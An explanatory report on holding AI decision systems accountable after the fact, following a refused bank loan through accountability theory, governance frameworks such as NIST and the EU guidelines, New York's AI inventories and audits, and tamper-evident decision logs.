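# Auditability and explanation: holding AI systems to account after the fact

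## What does it mean to hold an AI system to account after the fact?

Organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. When someone objects to a result, accountability after the fact concerns whether anyone can find out what happened, whether anyone has to justify it, and whether anyone puts it right.

Suppose a woman applies for a bank loan. The bank runs her details through a credit-scoring model, her score falls below the cut-off, and the bank sends her a rejection letter without any loan officer having read her application.

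An applicant turned down by a bank's model will want to know which facts about her counted against her and whether they were correct. She may also ask what would have to change for her to be accepted, and whether a person can review the decision. A court hearing her complaint will ask the narrower question of whether the bank broke a legal duty to her. It needs evidence of how the decision was made that day, with the version of the model then in use. A regulator, which has thousands of applicants to consider, will ask whether the model turns down some groups more often than others without good reason, whether the bank ever tested for that, and who approved the model for use.

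People can ask different questions about the same system, and the answer to one may not help with another. Kroll (2020) illustrates this with credit scoring in *Accountability in Computer Systems*. An examiner can ask whether the score reflects the borrower's risk of default. They can also look at the lending process around it, including the loan officers and the applicants, some of whom will try to game the system. Or they can ask whether the whole credit market discriminates unduly against disadvantaged groups. A score that predicts default very well may still contribute to that discrimination.

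### An actor and a forum

Much of the literature on AI accountability takes its definition from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, wrote about the European Union. Bovens complained that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever has a claim to the account, such as a court, regulator, auditor or parliament.

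In the loan case, the actor is the bank. Bovens accepts organisations as actors and notes that courts and regulators often prefer to deal with an organisation because they then don't have to work out which employee did what.

An account in this sense is given under a duty to someone. A page on the bank's website about its commitment to responsible AI doesn't qualify, because the bank could take it down tomorrow and addresses it to nobody in particular. Explaining a decision is also different from justifying it. "Your score was too low" explains the refusal, though poorly. To justify it, the bank would have to show that the score was a proper ground for refusing the applicant, which means showing that the model does predict default, that the data were hers, and that the bank had a right to use them. The bank must account for its own conduct, such as choosing the model, setting the cut-off,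 and sending the letter without anyone reading the file.

The forum can then question the account and judge it. If the bank answers that existing debts decided the matter, a court can ask which debts, and where the bank got its information. It can judge that the bank acted properly, which is a good outcome. If it judges otherwise, the consequences might be damages, a fine, an order to take the decision again, or bad publicity. Bovens argues that the possibility of consequences, even if no one imposes them, separates giving an account from handing out information. The forum need not impose the consequences itself; many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but often secure redress.

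The applicant only partly meets this test for a forum, because she can question and judge a bank but can do little to it on her own. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) applies Bovens's model to 43 real disputes over AI and does treat affected people as forums, who make demands that the organisation accepts, resists or dodges. That describes well what people in her position are trying to do, but their success depends heavily on who backs them, and even official backing can fall short. Several European data protection authorities fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, but it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction.

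Bovens's definition also leaves the standards for judging the actor largely unspecified. *LAAF* (2026), which restates the definition for applications built on language models, makes those standards a separate element, alongside the actor, the forum, the process and the implications, and treats all five as necessary. The gap matters because, as Lechterman (2021) explains in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, accountability can establish whether someone complied with a standard but not what the standard should be. If a society has not decided whether a lender may score people on where they live, questioning the lender won't settle the matter. Lechterman does think that formal accountability can expose and discourage egregious wrongdoing in the meantime, which seems right, since a lender that scored the wrong person's data has no defence under any standard.

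### Who has to answer

The phrase "holding AI to account" suggests that the AI system is the actor, which sometimes suits the company using it. Pi and colleagues recount that when a customer complained about misleading answers from Air Canada's chatbot, the airline argued that the chatbot "is a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions". According to *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025), an AI system is accountable only if a forum can request information from the system, discuss it with the system, and sanction the system. Kun concludes that today's AI too often fails this test. According to Lechterman, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders have argued that people can sanction an AI system by modifying or deleting it. That may be true, but deleting a credit model would not get a rejected applicant her loan, and it would let the people who chose the model avoid responsibility.

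People and organisations therefore have to give the account, and usually several are involved. The *developer*, which European Union law calls the "provider", builds the system. In the loan case, this could be a software company that sells scoring models to banks. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The applicant is the *affected person*. An *auditor* checks the system, or the organisation running it, against a stated standard, and a *regulator* enforces the rules for a whole sector.

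Developers and deployers also answer to each other. The bank can demand an account from its software supplier under their contract, but even if that arrangement works well, the applicant may get nothing from it. Lechterman draws a parallel with the World Bank, which researchers found to be highly accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect.

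Companies can also try to avoid responsibility by using the division between developer and deployer. Job seekers in the United States sued Workday, alleging that its applicant-screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. According to Pi and colleagues, Workday replied that it only supplied software and that the employers made the hiring decisions, so employment discrimination law did not apply to it. The court rejected that argument. The lawsuit was still unresolved when Pi and colleagues wrote, which they attribute partly to the alleged harm being spread over thousands of applicants and many employers.

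### Before the event and after it

*Accountability in AI*, teaching material from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, divides accountability into two kinds, based on when it applies. *Anticipatory accountability* covers the choices people make while they design and build a system, and *remedial accountability* covers what they owe once deployment has begun.

In the institute's example of anticipatory accountability, a technical team decides which features of the data a model should use, and logs who took part in the decision and why they made it. In its remedial example, a rejected job applicant wants assurance that the software filtering CVs was not biased. The organisation uses its logs to show what it did about bias, and also explains what produced the applicant's result. The loan applicant is in the same position, and the bank can show her what it did about bias only if someone recorded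 it before she applied.

The institute calls remedial accountability "a necessary fallback rather than … a first resort". Few would disagree that a sound decision is better than an unsound one followed by an apology. But Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, so he would hardly count the anticipatory kind. In his view, consulting people beforehand may improve a policy, but it lacks justification, judgement and consequences.

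Some of this disagreement is about terminology. Bovens grants that officials who expect a bad verdict adjust their policies in advance, and *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) extends the point to bystanders, who learn from watching others go through the process. A bank that doesn't expect to be questioned has less reason to keep careful design records.

Kroll's argument gives a reason to treat the remedial side as more than a fallback. Engineers normally set a rule in advance and verify that the machine follows it. This works for bridges, but it works badly where the rule is contested or needs interpretation, as with fairness in lending, and organisations often use AI in those areas. A body that reviews cases afterwards can tell acceptable decisions from unacceptable ones even when nobody could have written the rule beforehand.

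### Answerability and auditability

The Turing Institute splits accountability into two components. *Answerability* means that identifiable people, along an unbroken chain from design to use, can be made to explain and justify the system's decisions in plain language. *Auditability* means that someone else can check the system's design, use and results from evidence. *LAAF* uses "answerability" for the whole relationship between actor and forum. The institute's narrower sense is more useful here because an organisation can have either component without the other.

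Suppose the bank's head of lending, whose name is on the refusal letter, agrees to meet the applicant. She could lose her job if the bank has behaved badly. But the bank kept no copy of the data it fed into the model, and the supplier has since replaced the model. So although she can describe the bank's lending policy, she cannot say what happened to this application, and nobody can check anything she does say about it.

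Now suppose a different bank stores every input, score and model version, along with the minutes of the meeting that set the cut-off. An expert could reconstruct the refusal in an afternoon. But customer service tells the applicant that the system made the decision. No one at the bank has the job of answering for the refusal, and no rule gives her or anyone else a right to the files.

Kroll recounts how something like this second situation followed the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Thirty-seven seconds after launch, software tried to fit a number into a format too small to hold it and crashed. The backup and active copies were running the same computation, so both failed, and the guidance system steered on bad data until the rocket destroyed itself, at a direct cost of about $370 million. The inquiry board traced this chain step by step but spread responsibility over programmers,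 designers, testers and managers, so no individual or part of the development team bore it directly. Kroll adds that the European Space Agency did answer as an organisation and changed its engineering practices, so the case shows a gap in individual answerability rather than a total failure. A refused applicant might well accept that if the organisation also reopened her case.

### Four words that are easy to confuse

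Policy documents on AI use "transparency", "explainability", "auditability" and "accountability" loosely and sometimes interchangeably. In *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (2022), Williams, Cloete and colleagues sorted these terms partly by whether the organisation volunteers information or an inquirer seeks it out.

Transparency means making information available. A bank might disclose that it uses a scoring model, what data the model takes in, and perhaps even the code. Anyone can look at this information, but no one in particular has to examine it, which is why Bovens calls transparency a prerequisite for accountability and not a form of it. The disclosure may also reveal little. Williams and colleagues quote earlier work by Kroll and others, which argues that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process was fair.

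Explainability means that the bank selects from what it knows and puts it in terms a specific person can follow, such as which of the applicant's details weighed most. In some places the law entitles the applicant to such reasons. But because the bank chooses what to include, it may select too narrowly or leave out whatever embarrasses it.

Auditability, which Williams and colleagues also discuss as "reviewability", lets the inquirer choose what to look at, so it requires evidence that the bank did not prepare for the inquiry. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes records *from* a system, which show how it actually ran, from records *about* it, such as risk assessments and test results. An auditor looking into the loan refusal would want both, because even if the risk assessment was flawless, someone may later have fed the model the wrong data.

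Accountability adds a duty to answer and the prospect of consequences. Williams and colleagues place it last in the sequence and believe it makes the other three enforceable. For example, a bank that faces no consequences for sending misleading explanations can keep sending them.

### Why AI makes this harder

Large organisations were difficult to hold to account long before they used machine learning. Bovens described the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what. AI adds to this problem because much of the work now happens in other companies.

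The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is a survey of firms conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the sector. According to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026), third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to a Chinese news report on the same survey, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Only about 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported. If anything, firms probably overstate how well they understand systems they depend on. A bank that doesn't understand a supplier's system can take formal responsibility for a refusal but can explain little about it.

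Opacity is a further obstacle to accountability. A person wrote the rules of an old-fashioned lending scorecard and could defend them, whereas a machine-learning model derives its rule from past loans. Kroll points out that people don't give a rule they leave to the system even the basic scrutiny they would give one they drafted themselves. According to Lechterman, accountability requires that the parties agree on who owes what to whom and that the actor is able to give the account. If a bank uses an opaque model, it may be unable to explain a decision even when it is entirely willing to.

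Some opacity is deliberate. When people in Idaho challenged the formula that set their budgets under Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, the state claimed the formula was a trade secret. Pi and colleagues follow the dispute over fourteen years. The claimants got around the secrecy by arguing that the state had denied them a meaningful chance to contest the cuts. In 2017 they won a court-ordered replacement for the formula, but the state had still not fully put it in place when Pi and colleagues wrote.

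Finally, AI systems change after release. Suppliers retrain and update them, so by the time the applicant's complaint reaches a court, the model that scored her may no longer be running anywhere. The Turing Institute therefore wants organisations to document a system's updates and retirement as well as its construction. 凤凰网 notes that when institutions share a supplier, one faulty update could affect many of them at once. Applicants at several banks would then have the same grievance, and none of the banks could see the pattern from its own files. Language models also produce probabilistic outputs, which *Follow the Norm* (2026) names among the sources of faults that complicate accountability. The same application submitted twice can produce different results, so an investigator who reruns it and gets an approval has learned very little about why the bank rejected it.

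## Which frameworks set out these duties, and how do they differ?

Since 2019, governments, standards bodies and academics have published dozens of frameworks for making AI accountable. The bank that refused the applicant could follow any of them in good faith, but how it handled her complaint would depend heavily on which one it chose. The frameworks can be compared on five questions: who must give an account, to whom, about what, by what procedure, and what happens if the account is poor or is never given. Most cover procedure at length but contain very little on the last question.

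### Guidance for project teams

Leslie's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a guide for managers of public-sector AI projects in Britain, is among the earliest of these frameworks. It already makes the Turing Institute's distinction between answerability and auditability. Its central idea is *accountability by design*, meaning that teams should build both into a system from the first design meeting. This requires people responsible at every stage and monitoring that begins early.

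Leslie also divides transparency into transparency of process, which concerns how the team built and introduced the system, and transparency of outcome, which concerns a particular result. Together they give a team three jobs. In the loan case, the bank would have to show that it had attended to fairness and safety throughout the project, tell the applicant in everyday language why the model scored her as it did, and defend that reason as a fair ground for refusing her. The bank would have to be able to explain the score before it could defend it. The institute and Britain's data protection regulator later wrote separate guidance on such explanations.

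Leslie proposes a *process-based governance framework*, a plan of who must do what at each stage, when they must follow it up, and what they must record. These records go into a single digital *process log*. The team also assesses the system's effects on the people concerned three times: when it defines the problem, before launch, and once the system is running. It publishes the assessment before launch and consults the public before the later review. Leslie lets the team set the date of that review in proportion to the system's likely impact.

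The process log lets the team control who sees what, which Leslie counts as an advantage. This is reasonable, since some of the data will be confidential, and rejected applicants and engineers need different explanations. But it also means the party under scrutiny selects the evidence. Leslie does want overseers to be able to probe the running system themselves, but a guide cannot give them a right of access.

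The European Union's equivalent appeared the same year. The European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, and the group produced its ethics guidelines nine months later (Smuha, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). The draft drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines contain seven requirements, the last of which is accountability, and a checklist that the European Audiovisual Observatory describes as mainly for developers and deployers.

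The accountability requirement has four parts. The first is auditability, meaning that internal or external auditors can assess the algorithms, data and design process. PANELFIT's *Ethical principles*, an EU research project's restatement of the requirement, specifies that systems affecting fundamental rights should be open to independent auditing, though companies need not always publish their business models or intellectual property. The second is the reporting of negative impacts. An organisation should be able to report which actions and decisions led to a harmful result. The third concerns trade-offs. For example, a bank that accepts a less explainable model because it predicts default better should record that choice and the reasons for it, and whoever made the choice should answer for it. The fourth is redress. People unjustly harmed by a system should be able to obtain it without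 great difficulty.

Leslie's assessment form includes a question about how a team might redress the harm it discovers, but the Expert Group starts from the person harmed, who may know about the harm long before the team does.

### What an account has to contain

In its papers, the Expert Group uses "accountability" to mean both a general principle that secures all the other requirements and a set of practices such as auditing. In *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi object that this imprecision hides political choices about which kind of accountability to enforce, and they aim to break the concept into its parts.

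"Accountability in artificial intelligence: what it is and how it works" sets out three conditions for accountability. The actor must recognise the authority of the forum it answers to, face questions from outside, and use a power that the forum's scrutiny can limit. In the paper's words, "To be accountable only to oneself means not being accountable at all". A bank that investigates its own refusals and reports to nobody meets none of the three conditions.

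They then list seven features of any accountability relation: its context, range, agent, forum, standards, process and implications. In their example, the context is lending. The agent is a bank using AI, and the forum is a customer, to whom the bank answers for the algorithm that rated her creditworthiness (the range). The standard is whether the data were discriminatory, the process is her request for an explanation, and the implication is that she may get the decision revised.

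Besides the features, Novelli and colleagues distinguish four goals that a lawmaker might have in demanding accountability:

- *compliance*, or binding the actor to a standard;
- *report*, or recording and explaining what the actor did;
- *oversight*, or gathering evidence and evaluating it;
- *enforcement*, or attaching consequences to the result.

Lawmakers tend to stress compliance and preliminary checks before anything has gone wrong. Afterwards, reporting and enforcement matter more, and oversight becomes a review of what happened. A lawmaker who cares most about reporting will write disclosure duties, while one who cares most about enforcement has to decide how to divide liability between, for example, a bank and its software supplier.

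The scheme is better for finding gaps in an accountability regime than for judging how serious they are. Anyone can check a bank's policy against the seven features and notice that it doesn't specify a forum. But Novelli and colleagues list possible implications ranging from recommendations and loss of reputation to fines and detention. They also hold that a regime lacking one of the four goals is a "surrogate" and still a form of accountability. A bank that faces nothing worse than a critical report could therefore have an entry for all seven features.

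Williams and colleagues use a similar list of questions but put "why?" first, because the purpose determines most of the other answers. If the applicant wants compensation, those legally responsible for her loss would naturally answer to a court, which would judge them against the law. If the bank's directors want the lending department to make fewer mistakes, junior staff answer to senior staff under internal rules. An organisation that never decides on a purpose risks what the political scientist Jonathan Koppell called "multiple accountabilities disorder", in which it tries to be accountable in every sense and satisfies nobody.

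One argument that transparency has little force without accountability starts from documents such as the Montreal Declaration, a well-known set of AI principles that its drafters called "points on a moral compass". The Declaration requires respect for people's autonomy, but it neither defines autonomy in any detail nor provides a means of enforcement.

Williams and colleagues argue this from policy documents and legal theory and do not measure what transparency does when nobody enforces it. They concede that telling people how decisions about them were made has value in itself, as a matter of respect. Their chart of mechanisms also includes markets and public opinion, so a bank that published embarrassing refusal rates might change its practices without action by a court or regulator. This pressure could help depositors, whom the bank wants to keep, but it is less likely to help rejected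 borrowers, because the bank has already chosen not to do business with them.

### Management frameworks

Companies mostly use more practical frameworks. The best-known American one is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary framework from January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) divides the work into four functions. *Govern* covers policies and roles, *map* is for working out the context and what could go wrong, *measure* is for testing and tracking those risks, and *manage* is for deciding what to do about them.

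NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) names "accountable and transparent" as a single characteristic of trustworthy AI, alongside others such as safety, privacy and fairness. In practice, most of the accountability is internal to the organisation. Senior leaders set expectations, and documentation can "bolster accountability in AI system teams". The accompanying playbook suggests things that organisations "can document": who is responsible for the AI's decisions, who must maintain and re-verify it after deployment, and who is accountable for ethical matters throughout. Such a record would have helped at the bank where it was nobody's job to answer for the refusal.

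The framework is also changing. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and a revised version is in progress. NIST has also added supplements, including one on generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note on critical infrastructure in April 2026. A bank that relies on the framework for its definition of harmful bias can't be sure that the next edition will keep it.

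ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI. Unlike NIST's framework, it leads to a certificate. RockCyber, a security consultancy, advises companies to start with NIST's framework and move on to ISO/IEC 42001 if they want certification. The certificate covers the management system as a whole, so a certified bank has shown that it has a procedure for reviewing its models, but it may still have wrongly refused an applicant.

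| Framework | Who owes the account | To whom | About what | By what procedure | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | Public-sector project teams and users of the system | Overseers, affected people, the public | The design process and individual outcomes | Impact assessments, process log, plain-language explanations | None of its own |
| EU Expert Group | Developers and deployers | Auditors and people harmed | Algorithms, data, design, negative impacts, trade-offs | Checklist, audits, reports of harm | Redress, with nobody named to order it |
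| Novelli and colleagues | Whoever exercises the delegated power | Whoever delegated it or may question its use | Any task in design, development or deployment | Anything from self-assessment to judicial review | Anything from a recommendation to detention |
| Williams and colleagues | Depends on the purpose | Depends on the purpose | Depends on the purpose | Law, hierarchy, professional judgement, politics, markets or public information | Depends on the mechanism |
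| NIST | Staff and teams with assigned roles | Mainly the organisation's own leaders | Risks of the AI system | Govern, map, measure, manage | Whatever the organisation decides |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation seeking a certificate | A certification body | The management system | Certification audit | No certificate, or loss of it |

Unlike the others, the two academic schemes set out what a lawmaker should specify, so their entries are broad or conditional.

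### The refused loan under two frameworks

Suppose the bank refused the applicant because its data supplier matched her to the credit file of another woman with the same name, whose unpaid debts lowered the applicant's score. Suppose too that the bank refuses 10,000 applications a year and that mismatched files account for 140 of those refusals, or 1.4%.

A bank following NIST's framework would have listed mismatched files among its risks and started measuring them. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so if this bank has set its limit at 2% of refusals, 1.4% is acceptable. The risk team records the figure, assigns someone to monitor it, and perhaps asks the supplier to improve its matching. The bank has then done what the framework recommends, even though the applicant still has no loan. NIST's suggested outcomes include a way for affected people to report problems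 and appeal results, so a thorough bank would at least hear from her. But it would use her appeal largely as information about how the system is performing, and would choose whether to reconsider her case.

The 2% limit does not matter under the Expert Group's requirement. The bank has turned one person down because of someone else's debts, which is an unjust adverse impact whether it happens once a year or 140 times. The bank should be able to trace how the wrong file reached the model, report the error, and give her an accessible way to have the decision corrected. Because the error involves her personal data, and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, an independent auditor should also be able to examine the system.

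The applicant would prefer the second approach, but redress usually starts with a complaint, and most people who receive a rejection letter don't know that the bank looked at the wrong file. If one in ten complains, the bank corrects only 14 of the 140 mistaken refusals. The monitoring that NIST recommends could find all of them. A bank that took both frameworks seriously would use monitoring to find the errors and then write to everyone affected, though neither framework can compel it to do so.

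### Accountability without a forum

The most common complaint about these frameworks is that no one has to follow them. The OECD's entry *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) classifies NIST's scheme as non-binding, and the Expert Group's guidelines were never law. In the group's glossary, which Novelli and colleagues quote, accountability may "fall short of legal consequences".

The frameworks are voluntary, which would matter less if they named a body that could question the bank and act on its answers, but they generally don't. Leslie mentions overseers without specifying who they are, and the Expert Group mentions auditors, who can criticise a loan decision but cannot overturn it (separate frameworks cover how to conduct the audits). Under NIST's scheme, the main forum is the bank's management, which chose the model. ISO/IEC 42001 gives an outsider some power, but only to withhold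 a certificate, and the bank pays that outsider. By Bovens's definition, much of what these frameworks describe is good record-keeping that someone else would have to use to hold the bank to account.

Lechterman objects, more basically, that people now use "accountability" for almost anything they would like AI to be. In the widest use, an AI system is accountable when all its features are justifiable to everyone concerned, so "accountable" means no more than "good". Lechterman would reserve the word for checking compliance with settled standards. In this sense, officials who faithfully carry out the orders of a genocidal regime are highly accountable in many respects, and so are software engineers who answer promptly to a boss interested only in profit.

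This seems right, though it applies more to the Expert Group than to Leslie. Leslie treats accountability as one of four principles and gives fairness, sustainability and transparency their own duties, so a team can tell which one it has breached. The Expert Group uses the same word for the overall principle and for the practices under it. In practice, if a bank can claim to be accountable because its model is accurate and its staff have had ethics training, it may start to treat an applicant's request for an answer as one more desirable feature to weigh against the rest.

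Lechterman cites a count of 84 sets of ethical principles for AI in 2019 and warns that competing standards let organisations choose the ones that burden them least. There has been no sign of consolidation since. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* database lists more than 2,200 measures for reducing AI risks, drawn from 47 frameworks. Many of those measures have little to do with accountability, but organisations looking for undemanding ones still have plenty to choose from.

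### From guidance to law

People usually defend voluntary schemes by arguing that somebody has to work out the content of a rule before a legislature can enact it. Lechterman accepts a version of this argument, since having organisations give accounts can be a first step towards regulation. We can test the argument by looking at what happens to such schemes over time, and three of them are now old enough to check.

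Leslie's guide won official backing almost at once. According to The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024), the institute published it with two government bodies as the UK's official public-sector guidance on AI ethics and safety. In 2021 the National AI Strategy called for an expanded edition, according to the institute's *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024), and the result was a series of eight workbooks. These came five years after the original guide and were also voluntary. The guide may well have improved the projects of teams that used it, but it put no new duty on a private bank.

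NIST's framework has moved a little closer to being enforceable. In February 2026 the US Treasury issued a version for financial institutions with 230 control objectives, which RiskTemplate (2026), a trade blog, calls the de facto standard for the industry. That is a compliance writer's judgement and deserves some caution. If it is correct, bank supervisors now have a detailed list to ask about, and they are a forum that banks take seriously. RiskTemplate also reports that institutions commonly assign accountability on paper to people who don't own the deployed models. An examiner could quickly catch this problem, which a rejected applicant would never discover.

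The Expert Group's guidelines had the most influence, since according to Novelli and colleagues they informed the EU's AI Act. Traceability is one idea that clearly carried over. The group defined it as the ability to keep track of a system's data, development and deployment, typically through documents. Williams and colleagues found that institutions mostly treat traceability as an aspiration, but judged that the draft Act's articles on records and logs came closer to a concrete requirement.

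Independent auditing carried over less well from the guidelines to the draft law. The Expert Group wanted it to be possible wherever a system affects fundamental rights, and AI used in the courts is a clear example. Yet under the draft that Novelli and colleagues examined, developers of such systems only had to carry out an internal assessment. The draft required an outside body for biometric identification where no harmonised technical standards existed. Novelli and colleagues also observed that Europeans were converging on general values such as fairness and privacy, while the rules on oversight and enforcement remained "quite undefined", with much left to the member states. The drafters could take a definition of traceability from the guidelines, but the guidelines did not specify who would question a bank or what penalty that body could impose, so the legislators had to settle those points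 themselves.

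## What must be disclosed and recorded so that a decision can be examined later?

Anyone who examines the refused loan months later depends on what people disclosed or recorded before the dispute began. Outsiders learn from disclosure that the bank uses a scoring model and roughly how it works, and they need records to reconstruct what the model did with one application. The applicant needs both, because without disclosure she may never learn that there is a record to ask for.

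### Documents and notices

Developers can describe a system in documents that come with it. A *datasheet*, proposed by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, describes a dataset, including who collected it, how, and what it leaves out. A *model card*, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, describes a trained model, including its intended uses and how well it performed on different groups of people. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) credits the two formats with establishing the norm that machine-learning products should come with structured documentation.

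A model card could help the applicant's lawyer. If the supplier tested the model only on people with at least five years of credit history, and the applicant arrived in the country two years ago, the lawyer can ask why the bank relied on it for her. But a card describes the model in general, so it won't show which data the bank entered when it assessed her.

A notice tells people that an organisation is using a system on them. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research and regulation on hiring software and finds that some candidates don't know that software screens them. New York City already requires employers to notify candidates, and the EU's AI Act will require deployers to tell applicants about AI screening. A notice is more useful to the loan applicant if it names the decision and a person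 who can retrieve the record, because she can't act on a statement like "We may use automated tools".

### Public registers of government systems

Governments can also list their systems publicly, so that journalists and researchers can find a system without having been affected by it. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard gives public bodies a template for describing each algorithmic tool, first in a short plain-language summary and then in more detail. New York City's Local Law 35 requires city agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year, but neither it nor the UK standard covers private banks.

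An obvious weakness of registers is that agencies fill them in themselves. New York is the best-documented example because State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, has examined both the state and the city.

The New York State Comptroller's 2025 audit covered January 2019 to November 2024. The auditors looked closely at four agencies, which used AI for tasks such as monitoring prisoners' phone calls and catching fraudulent driving licence applications. According to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*, they found that the state had no inventory of its AI systems. None of the four agencies had periodically checked its systems for accuracy and bias. The state's eight-page AI policy had two sentences on managing bias. The Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial recognition software from AI oversight, although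 the state's technology office had determined that the policy applied. The prison department's contract for phone monitoring didn't address bias that might expose a prisoner to an unnecessary investigation. Since nobody had tested for such bias, the department could not have told a prisoner whether this was happening.

The auditors also predicted that the state's planned inventory would miss some systems. When the state published its first inventory on 30 December 2025, only 13 of roughly 100 agencies had listed anything, for a total of 19 programs. New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) compared the list with contracts and public announcements and found several gaps. The motor vehicle department's facial recognition, in use since 2010 and already criticised by the auditors, was missing. The State Police were also missing, although contract records show that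 they use Dataminr, an AI-based threat monitor that the state's homeland security department did list.

The rules made such gaps likely. Agencies only had to report AI that could "directly impact the public", and they could ask the technology office to withhold an entry for privacy or safety reasons. The office didn't check the entries independently. Its director told a budget hearing that the list was probably "smaller than it should be" but did not know whether withheld entries explained this. An agency missing from the list may have no AI, may have AI that it considers internal, or may have asked for its entries to be withheld. The state could remove much of this doubt by requiring agencies with nothing to report to say so, and by publishing the number of entries it withheld.

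California reported that none of its agencies used AI in a high-risk way last year, despite public controversies over several programs. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists told New York Focus that the federal inventory works better, partly because federal agencies must determine whether each use could harm people's rights, privacy, health or safety.

The Comptroller's follow-up audit of New York City appeared on 27 August 2026. The city had only partly implemented all three recommendations from a 2023 audit, as Smart Cities Dive reported. It had not finished setting requirements for approving AI tools, procedures for data quality, or monitoring for accuracy and bias. It still had no complete inventory and no formal process for public concerns about AI, and some of its risk assessments were voluntary, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in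 NYC's AI governance* (2026). (The Comptroller has audited the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law separately.)

The city replied that its Local Law 35 report in March had documented a record number of tools. The longer list may well be progress, though it could still be incomplete. City law also required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to assess agencies' tools and take public complaints. City Hall had budgeted six posts for it but had announced nothing further when City & State wrote. An office that hears complaints might find unlisted systems faster than another round of self-reporting would.

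### What a log of one decision must hold

A register can help someone find a system, but to examine a single decision they need the system's *log*, the record it makes automatically as it runs. Suppose the bank's log for the refused loan shows that at 14:32 on 3 March, version 4.2 of the model received details including an income of €31,000 and unpaid debts of €9,400, and produced a score of 584, below the cut-off of 620. The log also shows that the system sent the refusal letter and that no employee reviewed it. Someone examining the decision later may need any of these details.

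| Missing item | What an investigator can no longer establish |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Whether the €9,400 of debts belonged to the applicant or to another woman with the same name |
| Model version | Which model to rerun; the current one might score her at 640 |
| Settings | Whether 584 was a failing score that day, or the bank raised the cut-off later |
| Output | Whether the model gave her a low score, or a later step refused her despite a good one |
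| Human action | Whether an employee read the file, overrode the score or did nothing |
| Time | Which credit file, lending policy and legal rules applied |

The log has to hold the values that the model received. To save space, a bank might instead log a customer number and look up the credit file when it needs it. But if the credit bureau corrects its error in April, an investigator who reruns the application in June will use the corrected file, get an approval, and perhaps conclude that the applicant was never refused on bad data.

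For a language model, the settings to record include the bank's instructions and the parameters that control how randomly the model picks its words. The bank must also store the output, because a rerun with the same settings may not reproduce it. If the log records only that someone approved the refusal, a reviewer cannot tell whether the employee clicked "confirm" after four seconds or spent ten minutes on the file. Recording when the employee opened the file and when they approved the refusal would distinguish the two cases.

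### Making a log tamper-evident

A bank facing a lawsuit has a motive to alter its records in its own favor. Engineers guard against this by linking the entries with *hashes*. A hash function turns any text into a short string. The same text always gives the same string, a tiny change gives a completely different one, and finding two texts with the same hash should be infeasible. The hashes shown here have four characters for illustration, while a common type of real hash has 64.

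1. The log's first entry records another customer's application. The system computes its hash, 7c1e.
2. The second entry records the applicant's refusal with a score of 584. The system copies 7c1e into this entry and then hashes the whole entry, which gives b052.
3. The third entry, about the next customer, contains b052, and its own hash is e9d4.
4. Months later, an employee changes 584 to 484 so that the refusal looks more clear-cut. An auditor recomputes the hash of the second entry and gets 31fa. The third entry still contains b052, so the auditor knows that someone has altered the second.

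An employee with full access could rewrite the later entries too, so that all the hashes match again. The usual defence is to regularly deposit the latest hash with an outsider. If a regulator already holds e9d4, it can detect the forgery because the rewritten chain will end in a different hash.

Nian and colleagues rank logs by integrity, from level 0 to level 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries, but the entries aren't linked by hashes. Level 2 adds the chain of hashes, and level 3 adds digital signatures, which let a third party verify the record without trusting the system that made it. The third party must still place some trust in whoever holds the signing key. If the bank holds it, the bank can rewrite the log and sign it again, and only a copy of the hash kept outside the bank would reveal the change.

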